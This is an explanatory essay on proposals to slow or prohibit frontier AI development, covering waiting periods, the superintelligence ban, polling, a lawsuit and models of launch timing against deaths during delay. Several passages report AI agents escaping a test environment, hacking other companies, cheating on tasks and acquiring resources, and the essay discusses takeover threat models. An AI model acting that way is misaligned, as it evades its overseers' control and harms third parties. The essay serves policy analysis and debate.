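On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the tools to be ready in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they didn't say when that would be.

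OpenAI supported the effort, saying that AI might eventually speed up the development of frontier models so much that the world would need to slow it down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* argues for preparing early because pacing requires cooperation between companies and eventually between governments, and without groundwork they may be unable to coordinate or may have to use much worse methods.

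By September, Amodei had concluded that the slowdown should start immediately. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and he worried that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet.

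He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

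In November, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The most specific is a waiting period, meant to keep AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after producing a much more capable model, a developer could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could extend the wait considerably. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the other principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block a model's training as well as its release, and a model that became more capable without becoming correspondingly safer could not go ahead.

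A waiting period before developers can use a new model delays the next one by less than the full wait, because they can keep working with the old model. Suppose building the next model would take six months with the old model's help, but three with the new one's. During a 90-day wait, developers do half the work with the old model, and then they finish the rest in about six weeks with the new one. The next model therefore arrives about six weeks late. If the whole job took only 18 days with the new model's help, the same wait would delay the next model by about 81 days. A waiting period of fixed length therefore causes a longer delay when new models speed up development more.

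Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. In the first example, this would delay the next model by only a week. During the wait, only safety and security researchers get the new model's help.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has a more ambitious proposal called Plan A. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it in a podcast summary, the world would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was better, faster and cheaper than top human experts. By then AI would already have transformed the economy, with GDP growing by about 85 percent in 2032–33. Countries would hold growth to one doubling a year by trading a limited supply of permits for computing power, and would pay their citizens a dividend from the proceeds. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans would still have jobs.

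| Proposal | What would slow down | When | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's late pause | Scaling up and deploying AGI | Once AGI is available, for months or a few years | The leading developer, or governments |
| The July letter | Automated AI development | If it becomes necessary | Companies and governments, using tools still to be developed |
| Amodei, September | Growth in the capabilities of frontier models | Now | Companies and democratic governments, then other governments if possible |
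| Amodei, November | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | For the first 60 to 90 days, or longer | Congress, then a government agency |
| Plan A | Growth in computing power, then progress beyond top-expert AI | Growth first, with the pause in the mid-2030s | Countries acting together |

Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody solved alignment. Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would hold back great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, and he doesn't expect anyone to solve it in time.

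### Recognising the moment

In Bostrom's model, everyone knows when AGI arrives, but real systems improve unevenly. Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, yet in August it did none of Anthropic's measured research work without supervision. A company could pass the right moment for a pause while its staff were still arguing about whether they had reached it. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help.

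Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50 km/h when the only sensible thing was to stop the car. After the November essay, he changed the 50 km/h to 85. He supposes that Anthropic could lose control of its AI after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then gain humanity only 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits.

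Amodei's waiting period doesn't require anyone to identify the last safe moment, because it would apply to every much stronger model, whether or not anyone called it AGI. A testing policy works similarly, since repeated failures can stop a launch before anyone agrees on what the system is. Both help if danger increases gradually and gives warnings. If the first clear warning came too late, only a stop well before the threshold would be safe. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop also depends on the company noticing the danger in time.

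The pause itself may also be dangerous. In Bostrom's model, AI can't cause a catastrophe until someone launches it. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment and then hacked other companies. Suppose an AGI in the laboratory has a 1 percent chance each month of escaping and killing everyone, and an immediate launch carries a 20 percent risk. A pause of 3.6 months would reduce the total risk to about 17 percent. A pause of 1.3 years would increase it to about 23 percent, even though the launch itself would be much safer by then. Developers who want a long pause therefore need to contain the system well, or stop before it is capable enough to escape.

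### Keeping a lead to spend

A developer ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to pause and work on safety. Bostrom considers such a pause relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader might manage a pause of 3.6 months but not one of 1.3 years.

Racing to the threshold doesn't necessarily lengthen the lead, since rivals can race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he argues that a leader can also pull its rivals towards safer practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of those practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

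This may work for practices that cost little, but a long delay costs a company much more. Anthropic's own wait is far shorter than the one Amodei recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents this as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but each gains by continuing while the others wait. A law that bound them all would remove that temptation, at least within one country. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could both temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

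Häggström thinks a company shouldn't wait for such guarantees. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. But a company that stops alone may only let a rival reach the threshold first. In that case, how much stopping improves safety depends on how careful the rival is and whether the company's example persuades anyone else to stop.

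### Who gains from the rules

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also raises the question of who would benefit most from the rules, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei had already written in September that people accused Anthropic of regulatory capture when it supported regulation.

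The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small firm with weaker models would not have to pay to comply. The waiting period would also be an odd choice for a leader that wanted to protect its position. The version Anthropic has adopted applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a rival that was catching up could use its new model immediately.

The charge applies better to other parts of the plan. A new company approaching the frontier would have to accept outside testing and embedded evaluators, and a rich incumbent could bear the expense and delay more easily. The leading companies also know the most about testing frontier models, so the agency would probably rely on their advice when setting standards. Congress could reduce both advantages by funding the tests and having independent researchers write the standards.

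## The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown safe and people agree

Amodei's rules would slow companies down on their way to superintelligence, but other people want companies to stop before they reach it. The best-known version of this position is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

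More than 100,000 people had signed the Statement by the end of 2025, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and five Nobel laureates. The title of Transformer's article, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, illustrates the range of signatories. An earlier letter from the same institute, in March 2023, asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 Statement replaces that letter's end date with a test of safety.

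The test is loose because the signatories give no figure for how safe is safe enough and don't say whose support counts as public buy-in. It is also unclear how scientists could agree that a machine nobody has built is safe. Physicists did something similar before the first atomic test in 1945, when they calculated that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire, but they could do this because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a neural network acquires its aims.

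### Why supporters would not risk a first attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest argument for prohibition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, and they can't read its aims from those numbers. The AI may also behave well in training because of aims that lead it to behave differently later. Similarly, evolution gave humans a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but humans later invented sweeteners with no calories.

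Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, add that AI is unlikely to stop at human level. Within a year, AI went from never beating a human professional at Go to never losing to the strongest. They expect a superintelligence to pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. It would have uses for the resources that people need to live, and it could take them. They write that if researchers build it with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

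Engineers usually make things safe by learning from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence, because a method can succeed on every AI too weak to overpower humanity and then fail on the first one that is strong enough. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs. Governments can lift a ban that turns out to be unnecessary, and humanity then gets the benefits late, but if launching a superintelligence turns out to be a mistake, nobody is left to correct it.

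Some researchers who also fear an AI takeover think it is much too confident to say that a launch would almost certainly kill everyone. They put the risk at 1 to 40 percent, and ask how anyone can know that all the available safety work will fall short, including work done with the help of AIs near human level. They would rather combine many partial measures than rely entirely on a global ban that may never happen. Supporters of a ban reply that the people who want to launch should have to show that the safety work is enough. That is a good reason to withhold permission for a launch, but it isn't evidence that a launch would almost certainly be fatal. The case for a ban lasting decades is much weaker if the risk is 5 percent than if it is 95 percent.

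The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recall that AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. OpenAI told the public at the end of July and at first understated the incident's severity. This gives little reason to think that a leading company can control a much more capable system. But the failures were visible and happened while the agents were still too weak to do irreversible harm, so researchers can study what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest if the first dangerous failure comes without such a warning.

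The book proposes a treaty under which countries would move the computer chips that can train powerful AI into places that inspectors monitor, and outlaw research that makes such AI easier to build. It suggests a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024 for anyone without supervision. Governments would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre, and whether they could agree on this is a separate question. The treaty would stop development far earlier than the Statement requires, since the signatories object only to superintelligence. Under the Statement alone, companies could keep improving their models until someone judged that the next one might be superintelligent.

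### How Yudkowsky came to want a ban

Yudkowsky has changed his mind about building superintelligence more than once. As a teenager in the late 1990s, he wanted it as soon as possible and assumed that anything that intelligent would also be good. By 2008 he thought it would kill everyone unless its builders took great care, and he wanted a careful group to finish first. He thought plans that needed everyone's cooperation were impossible.

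Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not find a solution to alignment, and in 2020 it reported that its main line of research had largely failed. In an April 2022 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time and suggested that people aim to "die with dignity". In March 2023 he declined to sign the letter asking for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He called instead, in *Time*, for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs. The institute made public campaigning its priority in 2024, and his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025.

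His earlier plan depended on at least one group learning how to align a superintelligence before anyone built one. Once he stopped believing this would happen, it no longer mattered to him who built it first. A ban also began to look less hopeless, because frontier AI turned out to need huge data centres and chips that very few companies can make. A treaty would therefore need the agreement of the governments whose countries have the chips, which is still very hard to get, but easier than making every programmer on Earth comply.

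It is debatable how much his change of mind should persuade others. The failure of one small institute's mathematical research is some evidence of how hard the problem is, but it is weaker evidence about methods that became possible only once researchers had capable models to experiment on.

### What supporters would be waiting for

Most people who argue for a prohibition would accept superintelligence eventually. The Statement describes how the ban would end. One signatory, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, would allow it once the risk of everyone dying is very low: "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced humans will one day build it. Because these advocates are arguing for a delay, they have to account for the people who die during it.

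Supporters of prohibition usually answer that delay only postpones the benefits, while extinction is permanent. This is true for humanity as a whole, but an eighty-year-old woman with heart failure who dies during the delay loses the benefits entirely.

Supporters of a prohibition have a better answer if the risk is as high as they believe, because even Bostrom's formula then gives a long wait. If a launch today were 99 percent likely to kill everyone and safety work removed 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait for people now alive would be about 22 years. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can therefore oppose a launch today without giving any weight to future generations.

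The two sides would disagree at the end of those 22 years, when the launch is due under the formula at a risk of 32 percent. There would be no scientific consensus that this was safe. In Bostrom's example of a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, his formula gives a launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of about 19 percent. Under the stricter standard, if "safely" means a risk of 1 percent, the wait is about 37 years. At 170,000 deaths a day, some 1.7 billion people would die in the extra 28 years. If superintelligence could prevent every death, the earlier launch, with its 81 percent chance of success, would have saved about 1.4 billion of them on average. But the later launch is nearly 18 percentage points less likely to kill everyone, which, with eight billion people alive, also saves about 1.4 billion lives on average.

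By this rough count, waiting until the risk falls to 1 percent harms people now alive about as much as it helps them. Launching after about 19 years, at a risk of about 7 percent, would be better for them. The case for the stricter standard therefore rests mainly on the interests of people not yet born, or on the view that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them.

Delay would also do less harm if other AI kept improving medicine in the meantime. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute looks forward to AI tools that help solve humanity's most pressing problems while superintelligence stays off limits. That is plausible under the Statement, since companies could keep building quite powerful tools. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would allow less of this, because it would stop the training of more capable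 general models.

### Whose permission a launch would need

Counting the lives saved or lost cannot show whether people agree to the risk, which is the Statement's second condition. Häggström argues that a gamble with everyone's life needs their informed consent. He accepts that requiring every person's consent would amount to a permanent ban, which even he finds excessive, so his minimum is the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He criticizes Bostrom's paper on timing for never mentioning consent, and considers the omission elitist. He also doubts that people would agree. He guesses that most would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would find the proposed trade absurd.

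One reply is that dying people have not consented to a delay either, and many of them lose their only chance of survival with each day of waiting.

Ordinary medical ethics only partly supports this reply. A dying patient may agree to a dangerous operation. But if the operation might also release a gas that killed everyone else in the hospital, her agreement would not be enough. The other patients could refuse without her permission, even though she would die as a result. Launching a superintelligence is like that operation, because whoever launches it also puts everyone else at risk.

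The medical comparison raises two problems for Häggström. First, governments enforcing a prohibition would use force to stop people who want to build the technology or benefit from it, which goes beyond refusing to take part. Second, a majority vote isn't consent in the medical sense, because sixty percent of the patients in a hospital can't volunteer the other forty percent for an operation. Häggström's standard is democratic, and someone who takes individual consent seriously could object that it permits far too much.

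Requiring public agreement would at least give the dying a vote, though they would probably be outvoted. Bostrom's simple formula implies that people with few years left should want a much earlier launch than the young, and a majority would tend to choose a date in between. Children, who have the most years to lose if the launch fails, could not vote.

Häggström's rule also makes waiting the default if no majority forms. The best defence of this is that people who refuse now can agree later, but nobody would survive a failed launch to vote again. Waiting is not neutral, because some people will die before a second vote. But a dying person's claim on the benefits does not entitle anyone to risk the lives of people who have refused.

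### What Americans tell pollsters

There has been no global vote on superintelligence, and most of the available polls come from the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people. The figure that campaigners quote most is 64 percent, which combines the 30 percent of respondents who thought that nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI" and the 34 percent who thought that developers should do so only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe. Only 16 percent were content for development to continue under present conditions. These figures come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an online survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read that superhuman AI significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually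 all cognitive tasks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

So 64 percent would keep superintelligence from being built now, but only the 34 percent clearly share the Statement's position. The rest of the 64 percent would keep the ban even after scientists were satisfied. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a separate result from the same survey, in which 64 percent also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

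The survey did mention benefits. Fifty-eight percent considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 22 percent considered it a bad one. Sixty-six percent thought possible human extinction a good reason not to build it. But people rated each reason separately, so the answers don't show whether they would accept, say, a 10 percent chance of extinction in exchange for a cure for ageing. Seventy-two percent of those who knew most about what AI can already do were among the opponents, compared with 49 percent of those who knew least.

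Later polls point the same way, though the results depend heavily on wording. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63 percent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. Polls that month differed on what people want done. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would slow AI down but not stop it, while Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports large support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. Someone can consistently want AI in general to continue slowly and superintelligence to wait, but support for a pause is harder to reconcile with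 the CBS result.

One survey question did mention a possible drawback of caution, which was losing ground to a rival. In a Fox News survey of registered voters, described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten chose a careful approach to manage the risks and two in ten chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Pollsters don't appear to have asked people whether they would still wait if they or their parents might die of something that superintelligence could have cured. Support for a ban might well fall if they did, especially among older people, who were more likely than average to oppose superhuman AI in the Bryson Gillette survey and who would have the most to gain from an early success.

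### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The order would cover systems more capable than today's and would forbid AI from directing research on its own into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

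The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the groups call unlawful include trying to build AGI or superintelligence, letting AI improve itself, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. They say the companies' work has forced them to divert money and staff from other projects. They also call that work a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health or safety.

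Much of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of the defendants' own warnings. It quotes Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are weaker evidence of its size, because Amodei's 25 percent is a personal judgement and includes bad outcomes short of extinction.

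The harm from delay could matter in court. When California judges decide whether something is a nuisance, they generally weigh the harm it does against its usefulness to society. The companies could therefore point to patients future models might save, and the plaintiffs would have to explain why those patients should wait.

Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Florida had already asked a court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending. A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If it succeeds, the companies will find it harder to agree voluntarily to slow down, and anyone who wants them to stop will depend more on legislators and judges.

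## What earlier superintelligence would be worth to people now alive

Arguments for building superintelligence sooner usually begin with the people who die while it is delayed. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. United Nations figures are slightly higher, at 63 million deaths for 2025 (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, *How many people die and how many are born each year?*) and a projected 63.6 million for 2026, or about 174,000 a day (Statistics Times, 2026, *World death and birth rate*). The number will keep rising for decades because the world's population is ageing, and the UN projects 122.9 million deaths in 2100.

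These figures include all deaths, but a delay adds only those that superintelligence would have prevented. Their number depends on what the new treatments could do and when people would get them.

### Counting the deaths

One advocate of faster AI development argues that AI-driven medicine might have saved nearly a billion of the people who would die during a ten-year delay. At the present rate, about 620 million people die in ten years. If yearly deaths keep rising by half a million, as they did this year, the total is about 660 million. A delay would have to last about fifteen years for a billion people to die, even if superintelligence could have prevented every death from the first day. If it could have prevented half the deaths at the present rate, a ten-year delay would mean about 310 million more deaths.

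Treatments would also take time to arrive. Suppose developers could launch a safe superintelligence today, and its treatments would reach people fifteen years later. Delaying the launch by ten years would cause no extra deaths during those ten years, because the people who die then would have died anyway. The extra deaths would come between years fifteen and twenty-five, among people the treatments would have saved. A slow rollout therefore changes who loses from a delay more than how many lose. An eighty-five-year-old with heart failure would gain nothing from an immediate launch, while someone of sixty-five might gain a great deal. The number of extra deaths falls only if people use the delay to speed up the later rollout, or if ordinary medicine saves some of the same patients in the meantime.

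A slow rollout hardly changes the best launch date in Bostrom's simple timing formula. With a 50 percent risk and safety progress of 10 percent a year, a fifteen-year lag lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 9.5. The date barely moves because the lag cuts what the average person can expect from a successful launch by about a third, no matter when the launch happens.

The advocate of speed would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. For people now alive, this seems right if superintelligence would prevent most deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million deaths on average. A delay that results in 620 million deaths therefore has to lower the risk by about 7.6 points to offset them, and one that results in 310 million has to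 lower it by about 3.8.

But this treats every death as an equal loss, which makes sense only if the people saved would live for a very long time. Suppose superintelligence cured diseases without slowing ageing, and the average patient it saved lived another ten years. A failed launch would take about 40 years from the average person. Even if a ten-year delay took ten years from each of 620 million people, lowering the risk of a failed launch by about 1.9 percentage points would save as many years of life as the delay lost. The difference between counting deaths and counting years of life will matter more as people die at later ages. The United Nations (2024) expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or older by the late 2050s, up from 17 percent in 1995.

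### How quickly medicine could improve

Amodei made the best-known optimistic forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after it arrives, and thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150. He blamed much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, since researchers need many patients and a lot of time to detect a small benefit. Covid-19 vaccines worked very well, and regulators authorised them within a year.

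AI has already shortened the first part of drug development. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a biological target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on that target. The company had a candidate ready for safety studies in about 18 months. More than four years later, in June 2025, it published the first evidence that the drug might help patients in *Nature Medicine*. Over twelve weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was far too small to show that the drug saves lives.

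Other drugs from AI companies have failed in the same way that conventional drugs do. In May 2025 Recursion dropped its lead drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels because longer-term data did not confirm promising early results.

BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, found that in the decade to 2020 a successful drug took an average of 10.5 years to go from its first human trial to approval. Regulators' review took about 1.3 of those years. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a scheme to review selected drugs in one or two months, which would still leave more than nine years of trials. About 8 percent of the drugs that entered trials won approval. A superintelligence that designed drugs well could raise this share greatly, which would bring many more cures at once, even if each still took years to test. Treatments for ageing may be especially slow to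 prove, because nobody can directly observe that a drug adds fifty years to people's lives until those years have passed. To approve such a drug sooner, regulators would have to rely on earlier signs, such as healthier organs or fewer deaths among the very old.

The treatments then have to reach people. At the end of 2021, a year after rich countries began vaccinating against Covid-19, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A pill that is cheap to copy might spread faster, but a treatment that needs specialist hospitals could take decades to reach the poorest patients.

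The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *A.I. & Economic Growth*, expects similar delays across the whole economy. Producing anything requires many tasks, and those hardest to speed up hold back the rest. Electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. Americans' average income has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and none of the great inventions of that period made it grow faster for long. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did, though perhaps over thirty years instead of five.

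The advocate of speed similarly argues that medicine needs general AI that can do all kinds of work, because better medical AI would not be enough. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. That may be right, but it also suggests that death rates would not fall until some time after superintelligence arrived, because other industries would have to catch up first.

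### Whether people could live much longer

Bostrom's best launch date depends little on how slow the rollout is, but a lot on how long people would live after a successful launch. His 1,400-year life expectancy requires medicine to halt ageing almost completely. Curing one disease at a time would achieve much less, because an old person who escapes one disease soon gets another. Demographers have long estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in rich countries.

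Some researchers doubt that human lifespans will increase much. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied deaths between 1990 and 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Life expectancy rose more slowly in those years than earlier in the twentieth century. They concluded that no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100, unless scientists find a way to slow ageing itself.

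The exception matters because Bostrom hopes superintelligence will slow ageing. Olshansky and colleagues have good evidence about medicine that treats one disease after another. We can learn little from their data about what a superintelligence could discover, since nothing like it existed during those thirty years. But the data do show that past rises in life expectancy are not enough reason to expect very long lives.

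If success gave people 100 more years on average instead of 1,400, the limit in Bostrom's simplest test would fall from 97 to 60 percent, and the wait would lengthen from 9.4 to about 14 years.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Ordinary research, or AI well short of superintelligence, might also lengthen people's lives. This would weaken the case for hurrying, because fewer people would die during a delay and those who survived would have less to gain from superintelligence.

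Bostrom accepts this. He imagines people becoming confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. They might then prefer to launch superintelligence in fifty years, when safety research had made it much less dangerous. The first five years would carry the usual risk of death, and the other forty-five together would carry about as much as four and a half years do now. For most people, waiting fifty years would therefore carry about the same risk of death as nine and a half years do now. If safety research removed 5 percent of the remaining launch risk each year, a 50 percent risk would fall below 4 percent over the fifty years.

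The breakthrough would affect the decision as soon as people could see it coming. They would then expect to live longer even without superintelligence, so a dangerous launch would put more years of their lives at risk.

In his more detailed model, safety research advances fastest just after AGI arrives, and the best pause changes with the death rate. In the table, safety progress is 5 percent a year before AGI and in the third stage of the pause. The first three columns of results use a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and the last uses 1.5 percent.

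| Years until AGI | Risk of launching today | Best pause if the death rate doubles | If it stays the same | If it falls to that of a healthy young adult | Same fall, with a lower discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 0 | 80% | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 5 | 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
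| 5 | 80% | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 7.4 years | 22.2 years |
| 10 | 80% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 20 | 80% | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |

Even an almost complete end to ageing sometimes leaves the best pause unchanged. One reason is that safety research slows down after the first 1.3 years, so more waiting achieves less, and the other is impatience. In Bostrom's model, each year of waiting reduces the benefit to people by 2.5 percent through death and 3 percent through discounting. Better medicine can remove almost all of the first loss but none of the second, so the total falls only from 5.5 percent to about 3.1. With the lower discount rate it falls to about 1.6 percent, which makes a much longer wait worthwhile. Part of the difference in the last column therefore comes from greater patience rather than better medicine.

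The table's column for a doubled death rate describes an extreme disaster. Bostrom's normal rate of 2.5 percent is already more than three times the real one, so doubling it would mean about 410 million deaths a year, over six times the present number. A smaller rise in deaths would therefore be a weaker reason to hurry than the table suggests.

One reader of the paper complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to live much longer without superintelligence, although he admits that this possibility could considerably postpone the best launch date. The complaint is fair, because even a small chance of living 1,400 years greatly raises life expectancy. If a thirty-year-old expects to live another 50 years and superintelligence is her only hope of a very long life, launching it today raises her life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills her is below about 96 percent.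 If there is a 10 percent chance that ordinary medicine will give her 1,400 years anyway, her life expectancy without superintelligence rises to 185 years, and the limit falls to 87 percent. If the chance is 30 percent, the limit falls to about 68 percent. An eighty-year-old has much less reason to count on such a breakthrough, so considering it widens the gap between what the old and the young should want.

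Progress so far gives little reason to expect a breakthrough in life extension soon. According to the United Nations, world life expectancy rose from 70.9 years during the pandemic to 73.3 in 2024, mostly because Covid-19 was killing fewer people. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) reports that mortality has declined over the past 25 years, but that gains in life expectancy have still not fully recovered from the pandemic. Better prevention and treatment will probably keep lengthening lives, but most people now alive would need something far more powerful to survive a delay of several decades in building superintelligence.

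### How much risk higher incomes are worth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models how large a risk of extinction this would justify. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

Let *c* be a person's yearly consumption, with the present American average set at 1. Jones uses 6 for the value of a year of life at that level, because American estimates of what people will pay to avoid a risk of death imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, around six times average consumption. He then compares different assumptions about richer people. In one of them, a year of life has the value

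*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*.

Doubling someone's consumption raises the value of a year from 6 to 6.5, and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9. No increase in consumption can raise it above 7. These figures are for *γ* = 2, where *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If *γ* equals 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value.

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year it runs. Society should keep running it as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the lives at risk, which is until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If *γ* is 1, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches about one in three. If *γ* is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and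 a total risk of about 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the average American should want to stop at once for either value of *γ*.

As in Bostrom's argument, poorer people have more reason to take the gamble. Jones's equations imply that someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and whose *γ* is 2, should want the AI to run for about five years even if the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent. Over those years, they would accept a 10 percent chance of extinction. This assumes their income grows as fast as everyone else's, which a growing economy doesn't guarantee.

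Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch and allows AI to lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept.

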